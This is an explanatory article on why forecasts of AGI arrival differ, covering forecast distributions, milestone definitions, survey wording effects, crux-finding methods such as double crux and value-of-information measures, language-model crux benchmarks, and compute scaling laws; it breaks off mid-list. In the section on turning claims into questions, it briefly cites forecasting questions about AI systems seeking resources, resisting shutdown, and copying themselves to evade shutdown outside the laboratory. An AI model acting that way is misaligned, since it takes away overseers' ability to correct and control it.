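# Why forecasters keep disagreeing about when AGI will arrive

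## What the forecasts say and what they are forecasts of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that matches skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work. AI researchers, economists, company executives and professional forecasters have been predicting for years when it will arrive, and their forecasts differ widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, reports that some leaders of frontier AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. It also cites a large survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast for a similar milestone was 2047.

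People in the field call a forecast of when AGI will arrive a timeline. Strictly, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches some defined milestone. Most of the public argument uses only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. People usually leave out the rest of the distribution and the definition of the milestone. Including both resolves some of the apparent disagreement about AGI, but much of it remains.

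### What a median leaves out

A timeline forecast can be drawn as a rising curve that shows, for each future date, the forecaster's probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. The median is the date where the curve crosses 50%.

A forecast's median date can differ from its most likely date. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the arrival of superhuman AI, and its title made 2027 look like their central estimate. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year and that their medians were somewhat later. Distributions over arrival dates tend to be skewed this way because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could arrive decades later than the most likely date. This long right tail makes the median later than the mode.

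A forecast's median also doesn't determine its odds for the next few years. *AIs Tackle Months of Verifiable SWE, Boosting Timelines*, which seems to condense a post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, includes one forecaster's numbers from earlier in 2026. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, the forecaster gave 19% by the end of 2028 and a median of mid-2032. For a further milestone, labeled "AI Stack + Conflict Parity" in the table, the figures were 17% and late 2034. The medians are more than two years apart, but the odds through 2028 differ by only two percentage points. If two people gave these forecasts for the same event, a chart of medians would show them disagreeing, even though they nearly agreed on the odds that matter for planning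 before 2029.

The gap between two forecasters' medians also depends on how steeply their probability curves rise. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo that produced *AI 2027*, maintains a quantitative model of AI progress. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, the model gave a 70% chance of an "automated coder", an AI able to take over an AI company's coding, by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, one of the modellers, thought this too confident and gave 60% and 80% instead. His curve rises by twenty percentage points in five years, or four points a year. At that rate, a ten-point change in confidence moves a date by two and a half years, while at two points a year it moves the date by five. So forecasters who differ modestly in confidence can have medians that look irreconcilable.

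### Where the forecasts stand

The widest gap among careful, recent forecasts is between those of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and those of the AI Futures Project. LEAP repeatedly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with outstanding records in scored short-range tournaments. The institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, gives the panel's answers from April and May. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecasts of 10 November 2026 and focuses on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder.

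| Forecaster | Milestone | Definition | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AGI | Better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Median 2050, if AGI arrives before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | AGI | As above | April–May 2026 | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI | November 2026 | Likely during 2027 |
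| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo) | Automated coder | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | April 2026 | Median mid-2028 |

Each of these forecasts is conditional. The LEAP medians are conditional on AGI arriving this century, to which the median panellist gave an 80% chance. Half of 80% is 40%, so the panel's unconditional probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40%, though medians across a group do not multiply exactly. An unconditional median would therefore be later than 2050. Since August, members of the AI Futures Project have forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the November figures are likewise conditional on no substantial deliberate slowdown. Those dates would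 also be later for anyone who expects governments or companies to hold development back.

The April row is out of date but belongs in the table because it shows what the group said about that milestone. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of the November update, explains that a Superhuman AI Researcher must handle all the programming on a frontier AI project and also match a top human team in choosing research directions, designing experiments and interpreting results. Anyone who expects that in 2027 must also expect the automated coder by then.

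The November forecast is also less precise than "2027" suggests. It depends heavily on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's AI progress is running at about twice its historical rate. Depending on how that and related evidence is extended, the SAR median falls in February 2027, in July or September 2027, or in mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the main conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read the same update and put the probability of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under". He and Lifland's group disagree about whether SAR in 2027 is more likely than not, but their probabilities may not be very far apart.

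### Which forecasts can both be true

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that the phrase "AGI arrives" can cover. Capability arrives when a system with the required abilities exists somewhere, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment follows when firms build the system into widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets or national security become measurable at scale. Computer scientists usually forecast capability and economists usually forecast transformation, so a researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be correct. The productivity gains from electrifying American factories came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster than wiring, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the same lags will apply.

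This clears up many quarrels between technologists and economists. It does little for the table above, where every row concerns capability.

Some of those rows differ in how much ability they require and in how many kinds of work. The automated coder has to do one kind of work for one kind of employer, while LEAP's AGI has to outdo nearly all human professionals in law, accounting, translation, management and every other desk-based occupation, so weakness in a single field would disqualify it. A person could consistently expect the automated coder in 2028 and LEAP's AGI in 2050, but would then be making a substantive claim that the second will take 22 years longer than the first. Mowshowitz expects the gap to be short, because a company with a superhuman AI researcher would use it to build the rest.

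Prediction platforms add another source of mismatch. To score or pay forecasters, they need criteria that someone can check, and such criteria tend to be narrower than the idea they stand for. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes platform dates earlier than survey dates. In early 2026, the community median on the forecasting site Metaculus was about 2033 for the site's definition of AGI.

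But differences in definition can't account for the two-decade gap between the forecasts for TED-AI and LEAP's AGI. Both terms cover cognitive work in general. TED-AI must surpass top experts, which is if anything a higher standard than LEAP's 90th percentile, though its "virtually all" is slightly more lenient than LEAP's "every". AI Futures puts the chance of TED-AI before 2028 between one in three and two in three. The median LEAP expert's forecast for AGI is 2050, even assuming it arrives this century. Some of the gap may be due to timing, since the LEAP panel answered about six months before METR's estimate came out and its members may have changed their views since.

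### How much the question itself matters

Another reason to be careful with survey medians is that the wording of a question can shift the answer by more than most people's disagreements. The best measurements come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues.

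One group of 1,714 respondents gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", which Grace and colleagues defined as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group of 774 gave dates for "full automation of labor", the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that are better at every task should be able, or nearly able, to take over every occupation. Yet the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of the first milestone in 2047 and of the second in 2116. All three rounds of the survey show a gap of more than sixty years.

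Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about tasks and the question about occupations produced different dates. Only the tasks question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents considered the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Respondents may also have counted physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks", or may have imagined actual adoption, even though both questions carried the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues, whose text was largely drafted by language models under human direction and review, also bring in adoption when they describe full automation of labour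 as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. It would be a mistake to explain the gap with RAND's three stages, because both questions, as worded, concern stage one.

The format of the answer also affects the forecast. Half the respondents were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for probabilities, while the other half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for years. For the same definition of high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away with fixed years and 17 years away with fixed probabilities, or about 2057 and 2040 counting from 2023. Grace and colleagues could not say which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the much-quoted 2047.

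The survey's dates are outdated, since the answers are from the autumn of 2023, though Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, still counted it as the most recent large-scale expert survey. It is still useful for showing how much framing matters. Changing the question format shifted the answers by seventeen years, not much less than the gap between the LEAP experts and the AI Futures Project, which is a reason to be cautious about any panel's median. It is a weaker reason to doubt people who have built explicit models and defended their numbers in public for years, since they have presumably considered the question from more than one side and their errors are more likely to lie in the models.

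Surveys have defined "high-level machine intelligence" in different ways. Sarma and colleagues also quote an older definition, under which machines need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The 2047 date is for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans, which is much harder. Attaching that date to the older definition makes the researchers surveyed in 2023 look much more sceptical than they were.

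### What remains after the definitions

Forecasters disagree even when the question is precisely defined. In a 2025 LEAP survey cited by Sarma and colleagues, one quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. These problems are a published list of famous open problems in mathematics, so there is little room for confusion about the target. Colleagues at the AI Futures Project share a model and a definition, but Kokotajlo's April median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Sarma and colleagues also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

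Six questions about the world account for much of what is left:

- Will each further multiplication of computing power keep buying as much new ability as the last one did, and can the supply of chips and money keep growing?
- Do high scores on tasks that a computer can grade carry over to messy everyday work, which Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes on the strength of data from inside OpenAI and Google?
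- How much of skilled work rests on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but never fully write down?
- Can AI systems learn lasting skills on the job, from about as little practice as a person needs, or does that require an idea nobody has had yet?
- Once AI does most AI research, will progress feed on itself, or will scarce chips and slow experiments hold it back?
- How quickly will firms put capable systems to work, and does the speed of adoption change the date of AGI itself or only the date of its effects?

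## How a crux is found and its value measured

Each of these six questions is a candidate crux. A question is a crux for someone if its answer would change their forecast. For example, continual learning is a crux for someone who would expect AGI in the 2030s if AI systems turned out to be able to pick up lasting skills on the job, and in the 2050s if AI systems turned out not to be. A shared crux is one whose answer would also bring two people who disagree closer together.

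People can disagree sharply about a question that is a crux for neither of them. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, also reports their forecasts of whether the US government would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment. The median forecast was 80% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics. But each group's median forecast of catastrophe was the same with the testing rule as without it, at 21% in the worried group and 0.1% among the sceptics, so settling their disagreement about testing would not have brought the groups closer on catastrophe.

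Some people also use "crux" for any event, however unlikely, that would shock them into a new view. Rosenberg and colleagues call this a red flag. The median sceptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1.3% after two AI-caused disasters of increasing size, but gave well under a 1% chance of seeing them by 2030. Someone who waits for that question to resolve will almost certainly learn very little. A useful measure of cruxes therefore has to count both how likely each answer is and how much it would matter.

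### The double-crux conversation

The Center for Applied Rationality, a non-profit that teaches reasoning techniques, developed a structured conversation for finding shared cruxes. Duncan Sabien described it in 2017 in *Double Crux*. Two people work through these steps together:

1. They pick a claim they disagree about. Different degrees of confidence in the same claim are enough.
2. They make the disagreement concrete by defining their terms and swapping the general claim for a specific test case or a decision that depends on it.
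3. Each looks for their own cruxes by asking, "What would I have to learn to stop believing this?" They compare answers until they find a statement that one of them believes and the other doubts, and that would change either person's mind about the original claim. This is the double crux.
4. They test it. Each imagines learning that they were wrong about the new statement and checks whether they really would change their mind about the first. If one of them hesitates, that person's belief probably rests on something else.
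5. They set the original claim aside and repeat the process on the new statement, until they reach something they can look up or test.

Suppose a modeller expects AGI by 2030 and an economist doesn't. The modeller's reason is that AI will soon do most AI research. The economist agrees that AGI would follow quickly if AI research sped up tenfold, but thinks experiments need more chips than anyone will have. Each would change their mind about AGI if they changed their view of how much research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips, so that question is their double crux. They can set AGI aside for now and argue about chips and experiments.

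The procedure has two limits for forecasters. A double crux may not exist, because what would change one person's mind may not change the other's. And step four tests whether someone would change their mind, which suits beliefs that people either hold or drop, but forecasters mostly adjust their probabilities, say from 70% to 60%. They first need a question precise enough to attach probabilities to, and then a way of saying how much it matters.

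### From a claim to a question

Almost no evidence can disprove the claim that "AI still can't do real work", because someone who believes it can always decide that the latest feat wasn't real work. A forecaster could replace it with a question such as "By 31 December 2028, will an AI system complete at least half of 100 randomly chosen jobs, each paying over $1,000 on a named freelance site, to the client's satisfaction and without human edits?" This question has a deadline, an observable event, a threshold and someone to judge the result. Like most resolution criteria on forecasting platforms, it is narrower than the original claim.

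The exact terms of a question matter more than one might expect. To ask about "transformative economic growth", Rosenberg and colleagues asked whether world output in some year up to 2070 would exceed 115% of the highest level in any earlier full year. They compared output with the previous peak because an economy can grow very fast for a year merely by recovering from a recession. They also specified World Bank data and excluded anything produced by AI outside human control.

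Participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes in two months. Every two weeks, the team turned roughly 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions, and everyone spent about ten minutes forecasting each one. This produced 33 questions. The team rewrote the best four with fuller criteria, and participants spent about an hour on each.

A question about an important issue could still fail as a crux because of its wording. Both groups thought it important whether AI systems tend to seek resources and resist shutdown whatever their goals. Yet when the question asked for four peer-reviewed demonstrations of such behaviour, the median participant in each group said the answer would not change their views at all. One worried participant explained that the behaviour would be easy to demonstrate. Another question on the same theme became one of the strongest cruxes in the study.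 It asked whether an independent evaluator would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory.

### Value of information

To compare such questions, Rosenberg and colleagues start from the event in dispute, which they call the ultimate question, U. For AGI timelines, U might be "AGI by 2035". Each forecaster gives a probability for U, a probability for the candidate crux C, and a conditional forecast, P(U|C), which is the probability of U if C happens. The probability of U if C does not happen follows from these three, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probabilities of C and not-C, must average to the forecaster's probability for U.

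The value of information (VOI) is how far one forecaster expects to move on learning the answer to C. The direction of the move can't be predicted in advance, since anyone who expected to end up higher should already have gone higher. Its size can. Rosenberg and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a yes-or-no event, the size of a move from an old probability p to a new probability q is:

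KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

VOI is the average size of the move over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

Every probability here, including P(C), is the forecaster's own. The logarithms are base 10. They give a change from 0.1% to 0.2% more weight than it would have if measured as a tenth of a percentage point, which mattered in a study where half the participants started near zero.

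Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who puts U at 20% and C at 35%, and who would put U at 28% if C happened and 15.7% if it didn't. The VOI of C is 0.0045. That number is hard to interpret alone, so they compare it with the value of learning whether U will happen, which is the most any question could be worth to this forecaster. C is worth about 2% of that maximum.

### Value of discrimination

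A question can teach both sides a lot and leave them as far apart as ever. The value of discrimination (VOD) is how far the gap between two forecasters should shrink once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement between forecasts a and b by adding the KL divergence in both directions:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

They then subtract the disagreement expected after C resolves from the disagreement now:

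VOD = D now − [w × D if C happens + (1 − w) × D if it does not]

A crux is convergent if the result is positive, meaning the pair should disagree less once the crux is resolved, and divergent if the result is negative, meaning they should disagree more.

The weight w is a probability for C, which the two forecasters usually estimate differently. Rosenberg and colleagues convert both estimates to odds and take their geometric mean, the square root of the product. If one person gives C 60% (odds of 1.5) and the other 20% (odds of 0.25), the combined odds are about 0.61, or a probability of 38%. The institute published a spreadsheet calculator and its analysis code, so anyone can try other numbers.

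An invented example illustrates the two measures in percentage points. Forecaster A gives AGI by 2035 a 70% chance, and forecaster B gives it 20%. A thinks crux C has a 60% chance of happening, and B thinks 20%. Both put a second question, D, at 50%.

| | A's forecast | B's forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 70% | 20% | 50 points |
| If C happens | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| If C does not happen | 40% | 12.5% | 27.5 points |
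| If D happens | 85% | 35% | 50 points |
| If D does not happen | 55% | 5% | 50 points |

With an average probability of 40% for C, the expected gap after C resolves is 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 27.5 = 32.5 points, so the VOD is 17.5 points. The institute's formula uses a compromise weight of 38%, which gives a VOD of 17.8, so the choice of average makes little difference here.

Question D would leave the gap between A and B unchanged, though each would move by 15 points whichever way it resolves. B would learn more from D than from C, which B expects to produce a move of only 12 points on average. The KL formulas also give B a higher VOI for D (0.034) than for C (0.026). However, they make D slightly divergent, with a VOD of −0.11, because the fall from 20% to 5% is a large move on a logarithmic scale.

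D fails because A and B already agree on how likely it is. Each person's present forecast is the average of their two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each answer is. If they use the same weights, the gap they expect after the answer can't be smaller than the gap they have today. So a question can only be expected to bring two people together if they disagree about how likely each answer is and their forecasts depend on the answer. Testing rules failed the second condition in 2023.

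If A adopted B's 20% for C and changed nothing else, A's forecast would fall from 70% to 50%. The remaining 30-point gap between A and B comes from what each expects if C happens and if it doesn't, and no answer to C can remove it. Even so, C is a much better question than those forecasters have found in practice. In the 2023 study, one of the best questions would have closed about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of forecasters.

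Rosenberg and colleagues also combined one group's conditional forecasts with the other group's probability for the crux. In the example, B expects to move 12 points on learning about C, but A, who thinks C is much more likely, expects B to move 21. A difference like this gives A and B a reason to bet, since A expects B to be surprised.

### Conditional trees

These formulas can only rank questions that someone has already written. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2024) describes the institute's other method of finding questions, which starts from experts' accounts of cause and effect. An interviewer asks an expert what would have to happen on the way to some distant outcome, what each step would make more likely, and what would change the course of events. Each step becomes a yes-or-no question with a date. The questions branch because the answer to one may change the probability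 of a later one or determine whether the later one makes sense at all.

Suppose C is "AI does most of the research at a leading company by 2029". Forecaster A, as before, gives AGI by 2035 a 90% chance if C happens. If C does happen, the next question might be whether the company's progress then speeds up without extra chips. If A gives this a 75% chance, and would put AGI by 2035 at 96% after a yes and 72% after a no, the weighted average is still 90%. If C doesn't happen, the question about chips matters less, and A may want to ask about new learning methods instead. The value of the second question depends on the answer to the first, which a flat list of questions wouldn't show.

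McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to obtain 75 questions about AI risk. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, conditional on how individual questions resolved. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews had on average about nine times the value of information (VOI) of the comparison questions, which were the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

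That is encouraging for structured interviews, but the popular platform questions were easy to beat because they weren't written to shed light on extinction. Eight people with similar training may also share blind spots. The result concerns only VOI, and questions that inform superforecasters don't necessarily bring them closer to the experts who proposed the questions.

### Language models as crux-finders

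Interviews and moderated calls take months, so several groups have tried using language models instead. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can propose informative questions. Its ultimate questions were 293 markets on Polymarket, where people bet on real events. For each market, the model received up to ten news articles and had to write one question that would resolve within a given 30-day window. A second AI system used later news to determine whether and when the question had resolved. The score was the KL divergence between the market's average price in the 24 hours before the question resolved and its average price in the 24 hours after. A question that could not be resolved scored zero.

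This is the same VOI that Rosenberg and colleagues use, with two changes. Dai and colleagues use logarithms to base 2, so VOI is measured in bits. They also average over many questions to estimate the typical VOI of a model's questions, because a market shows only what happened after the answer that came true, and that isn't enough to compute the VOI of any single question.

| Source of the question | Average score (bits) |
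|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B | 0.012 each |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.010 each |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.009 |
| Random moment in the window | 0.007 |
| Best moment in the window, chosen with hindsight | 0.129 |

Only the top three models did significantly better than picking a moment at random. The models scored far below the hindsight figure, though that is an unfair target because the largest price moves often follow events that nobody could foresee. More capable models scored higher, with a correlation of 0.90 between a model's score and its place on a broad capability index, but the sample was only eight models. Dai and colleagues left out the newest models because their training data might have included the outcomes.

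Claude Opus 4.6's questions had some practical use. When Dai and colleagues gave three smaller models the answers, the average Brier score of the models' market forecasts improved from 0.198 to 0.176. The Brier score measures squared error, so lower is better.

Small differences in wording greatly affected a question's score. One market was on whether the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether the French police would identify or arrest a suspect, and DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The market moved when the police made arrests, so Claude's question earned 0.135 bits. Charges followed four days later, when traders had already absorbed the news, so DeepSeek's question earned 0.002 bits.

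A price can move for reasons unrelated to the question, which adds noise to all these scores. A market also has only one price, so *CruxBench* measures what would inform the crowd and can't show what would bring two camps in the AGI debate together.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can predict what its own forecasts will depend on. They had models forecast the same event many times. They defined a crux as a question on which those forecasts differ and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They compared the cruxes a model predicted in advance with those found by using another prompt to contrast its finished forecasts in pairs. The events were 59 college basketball games, with nine forecasts each, and 15 Metaculus questions, with about 30 each.

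For every event, the researchers pooled up to 25 predicted cruxes and up to 25 discovered ones, grouped those that amounted to the same question, and counted the groups containing both kinds. In the basketball games, 13.4% of groups did, compared with the 39.2% expected if the labels "predicted" and "discovered" were shuffled at random. On Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. Predicted and discovered cruxes thus tended to fall into separate groups, and in that sense the models' predictions were worse than uninformative. Before one game, for example, a model predicted that free throws might be decisive, but its forecasts differed over how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier match.

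Vague predictions explain part of the shortfall, which shrank by about a third when Reber and colleagues asked for more specific ones. Identifying the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better but still missed most of what many forecasts revealed. In basketball, the overlap was 18.8%, against 25.1% by chance. The models were mostly small, and on Metaculus the predicting model hadn't seen the search results that the forecasts used. In basketball, though, it had read the same scouting reports, so missing information can't fully explain the shortfall.

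Reber and colleagues did not test people. If people are anything like the models, step three of double crux is less reliable than it looks, because the cruxes someone lists from memory may not be what determines their forecast. A forecaster could easily check this by writing out the forecast several times, weeks apart, and comparing the versions. The study also counts every crux equally, so we can't tell whether the models missed important cruxes or only trivial ones.

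Both of these methods study forecasts of events. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) instead studies arguments from Lex Fridman podcast interviews, made by people who may never have spoken to each other. A group of language models broke each guest's reasoning into a conclusion and the premises behind it, and sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs, definitions and values. The models also filled in premises the guest had left unsaid, which 76% of the 1,943 conclusions needed.

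The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. They judged that the conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs on existential risk, 37% of 2,358 pairs on jobs, and 26% of 1,030 pairs on human relationships. The supposed optimists and pessimists about jobs were therefore often talking about different things.

Within a pair of contradictory views, Koçak and colleagues separate root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root were settled. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the dangers are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is uncontrollable, agree about the current state of the technology and about how bad extinction would be. They disagree about forecasts and causes, such as how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. Across the corpus, differences over existential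 risk and jobs were also mainly about forecasts and causes, so evidence could affect them.

The method quickly produces a list of candidate cruxes, and two human coders checked the extracted arguments for a sample of 30 speakers. But a root divergence is a logical clash between two stated premises. Nobody has asked LeCun what he would conclude if he changed his mind about recoverability, and VOI and VOD can't be computed without such conditional forecasts. Some root divergences may turn out like the testing rule of 2023.

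### Where the measurements go wrong

Every method above for calculating a particular person's VOI or VOD depends on conditional forecasts, which people find hard to make. Someone who gives AGI by 2035 a 20% chance, gives C a 50% chance, and says AGI would be 50% likely if C happened is being inconsistent, because their forecast without C would have to be minus 10%. Rosenberg and colleagues threw out 13 incoherent forecasts, 2% of the total, but coherent forecasts can also be unreliable. After ten minutes' thought, the median worried participant said that a pair of escalating AI disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour on much the same question, the median answer was 17%, below the group's starting forecast, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

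Some of that spread arises because participants can interpret "if" differently. They might consider what the disasters would cause, such as tighter regulation, or what the disasters would reveal about the kind of world in which they happen. Rosenberg and colleagues think that most people did the second, which is the right reading for a forecast but can give odd results. For example, a forecaster may say that new safety laws would make catastrophe *more* likely, meaning only that governments pass such laws when AI has become frightening. Two people may also imagine different events that would resolve the same question as yes. If the question is about an AI that resists shutdown, one person may picture a system defying a government and the other a technicality in a laboratory test. Their conditional forecasts would then differ, although they might react identically to any actual event.

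People looking for cruxes also tend to favour questions that resolve soon, because they don't want to wait decades to find out who was right. The 2023 study looked mostly for cruxes that would resolve by 2030, although the dispute was about 2100, and the question with the highest VOI for the worried group was about economic growth up to 2070. This bias is less of a problem for disputes about AGI dates, because the outcome itself may be near. But it still favours questions about benchmark scores and product releases over those about matters such as tacit knowledge, where evidence comes in slowly and from many workplaces.

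Finally, the values of separate questions can't simply be added together. Suppose A and B find two more questions as good as C, each with a VOD of 17.5 points. The total would be 52.5 points, more than their entire disagreement. If all three questions are really ways of asking whether AI can do research unaided, the first answer reveals the other two, and learning all three closes only 17.5 points of the gap. Adding the values can also give too low a total. If AGI needs both a new learning method and far more chips, news of either one alone may change forecasts little, while news of both would change them a great deal. Measuring the combined value requires forecasts conditional on combinations of answers, which Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask for. Ten yes-or-no questions already have 1,024 such combinations.

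## Whether more computing power keeps buying more ability

AI companies have mostly trained each new generation of models with far more computing power, or compute, than the last. Forecasters disagree about how much general ability the next large increase in compute will add, which is a separate question from whether companies can find the chips, electricity and money for it. Two people could agree that someone will train a model with 100 times today's compute in 2029 and still disagree about whether it would be slightly better than today's models or able to do most office jobs.

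How much ability extra compute adds also depends on whether methods improve. It might add little if companies kept training models as they do now, but a lot if researchers keep finding better ways to use it. Sceptics mostly doubt that scaling up today's methods will be enough to reach AGI. But compute and methods have changed together, so past results rarely show the effect of compute alone.

### How a scaling law works

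Training a language model starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text. Researchers measure its errors by its loss. This is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates loss to compute, model size or the amount of data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

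L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

C is the compute. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never goes below, because text is partly unpredictable. A and α are positive constants, and α sets how quickly the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor falls in a straight line. The formula was fitted to a limited range of experiments, and nothing guarantees that the line continues beyond them.

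The best-known exponent comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and found that loss fell in proportion to C^(−0.05). Their formula has no floor, so the exponent applies to the whole loss:

- Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11%.
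- A hundred times the compute cuts the loss by about 21%.
- Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million times the compute.

For example, a model with a loss of 3 gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 5%. Ten times the compute would raise that to about 7%, and a million times to about 22%.

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later research and finds that nearly all studies get an exponent of about 0.05 when they leave out the floor. When the formula includes a floor, the exponent describes only the loss above it and must be larger to fit the same data. The floor may also make it impossible to halve the total loss. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their line, but they noted that it must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

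People who expect AGI soon tend to emphasise how reliable scaling laws are. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI fitted a scaling law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute, and the law accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. If compute grows by the same factor every year, a law like Kaplan's implies that loss falls by the same percentage every year.

Sceptics emphasise the rising cost of each improvement. If the first tenfold increase takes a training run from $1 million to $10 million, the fourth takes it from $1 billion to $10 billion, and each reduces loss by the same 11%. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls a power law "as weak as exponential growth is strong". The two sides accept the same formula, so more precise measurements of loss won't settle their disagreement.

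Forecasters disagree about how much ability a model gains when its loss, the average error in its next-token predictions, falls. Kaplan's scaling law doesn't predict this. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times the pre-training compute of the model before. By Kaplan's exponent, each step cut the loss by only about a fifth, yet GPT-2 struggled to keep a story coherent and GPT-4 could pass professional exams. One likely reason is that most tokens are easy to predict, and the few that depend on a correct inference barely affect the average. But the average doesn't show which tokens will improve next, so cutting the loss by another fifth could add more ability than the last cut did, or much less.

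### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

By 2025 there were signs that scaling up pre-training was improving models less than before. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes reports of large runs with disappointing results, which people mostly blamed on a shortage of good text. Companies turned to two other uses of compute. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as competition mathematics or code with tests, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Companies also let models write out much longer chains of reasoning before answering, which uses more compute each time someone asks a question.

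Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated the returns to both in November 2025. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, started from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition:

1. With 100 times the run-time compute, o1's score rose from about 20% to 80%.
2. With 100 times the RL compute, it rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.
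3. Earlier studies estimated that 100 times the training compute, roughly one step in the GPT series, is worth about 1,000 times the run-time compute.
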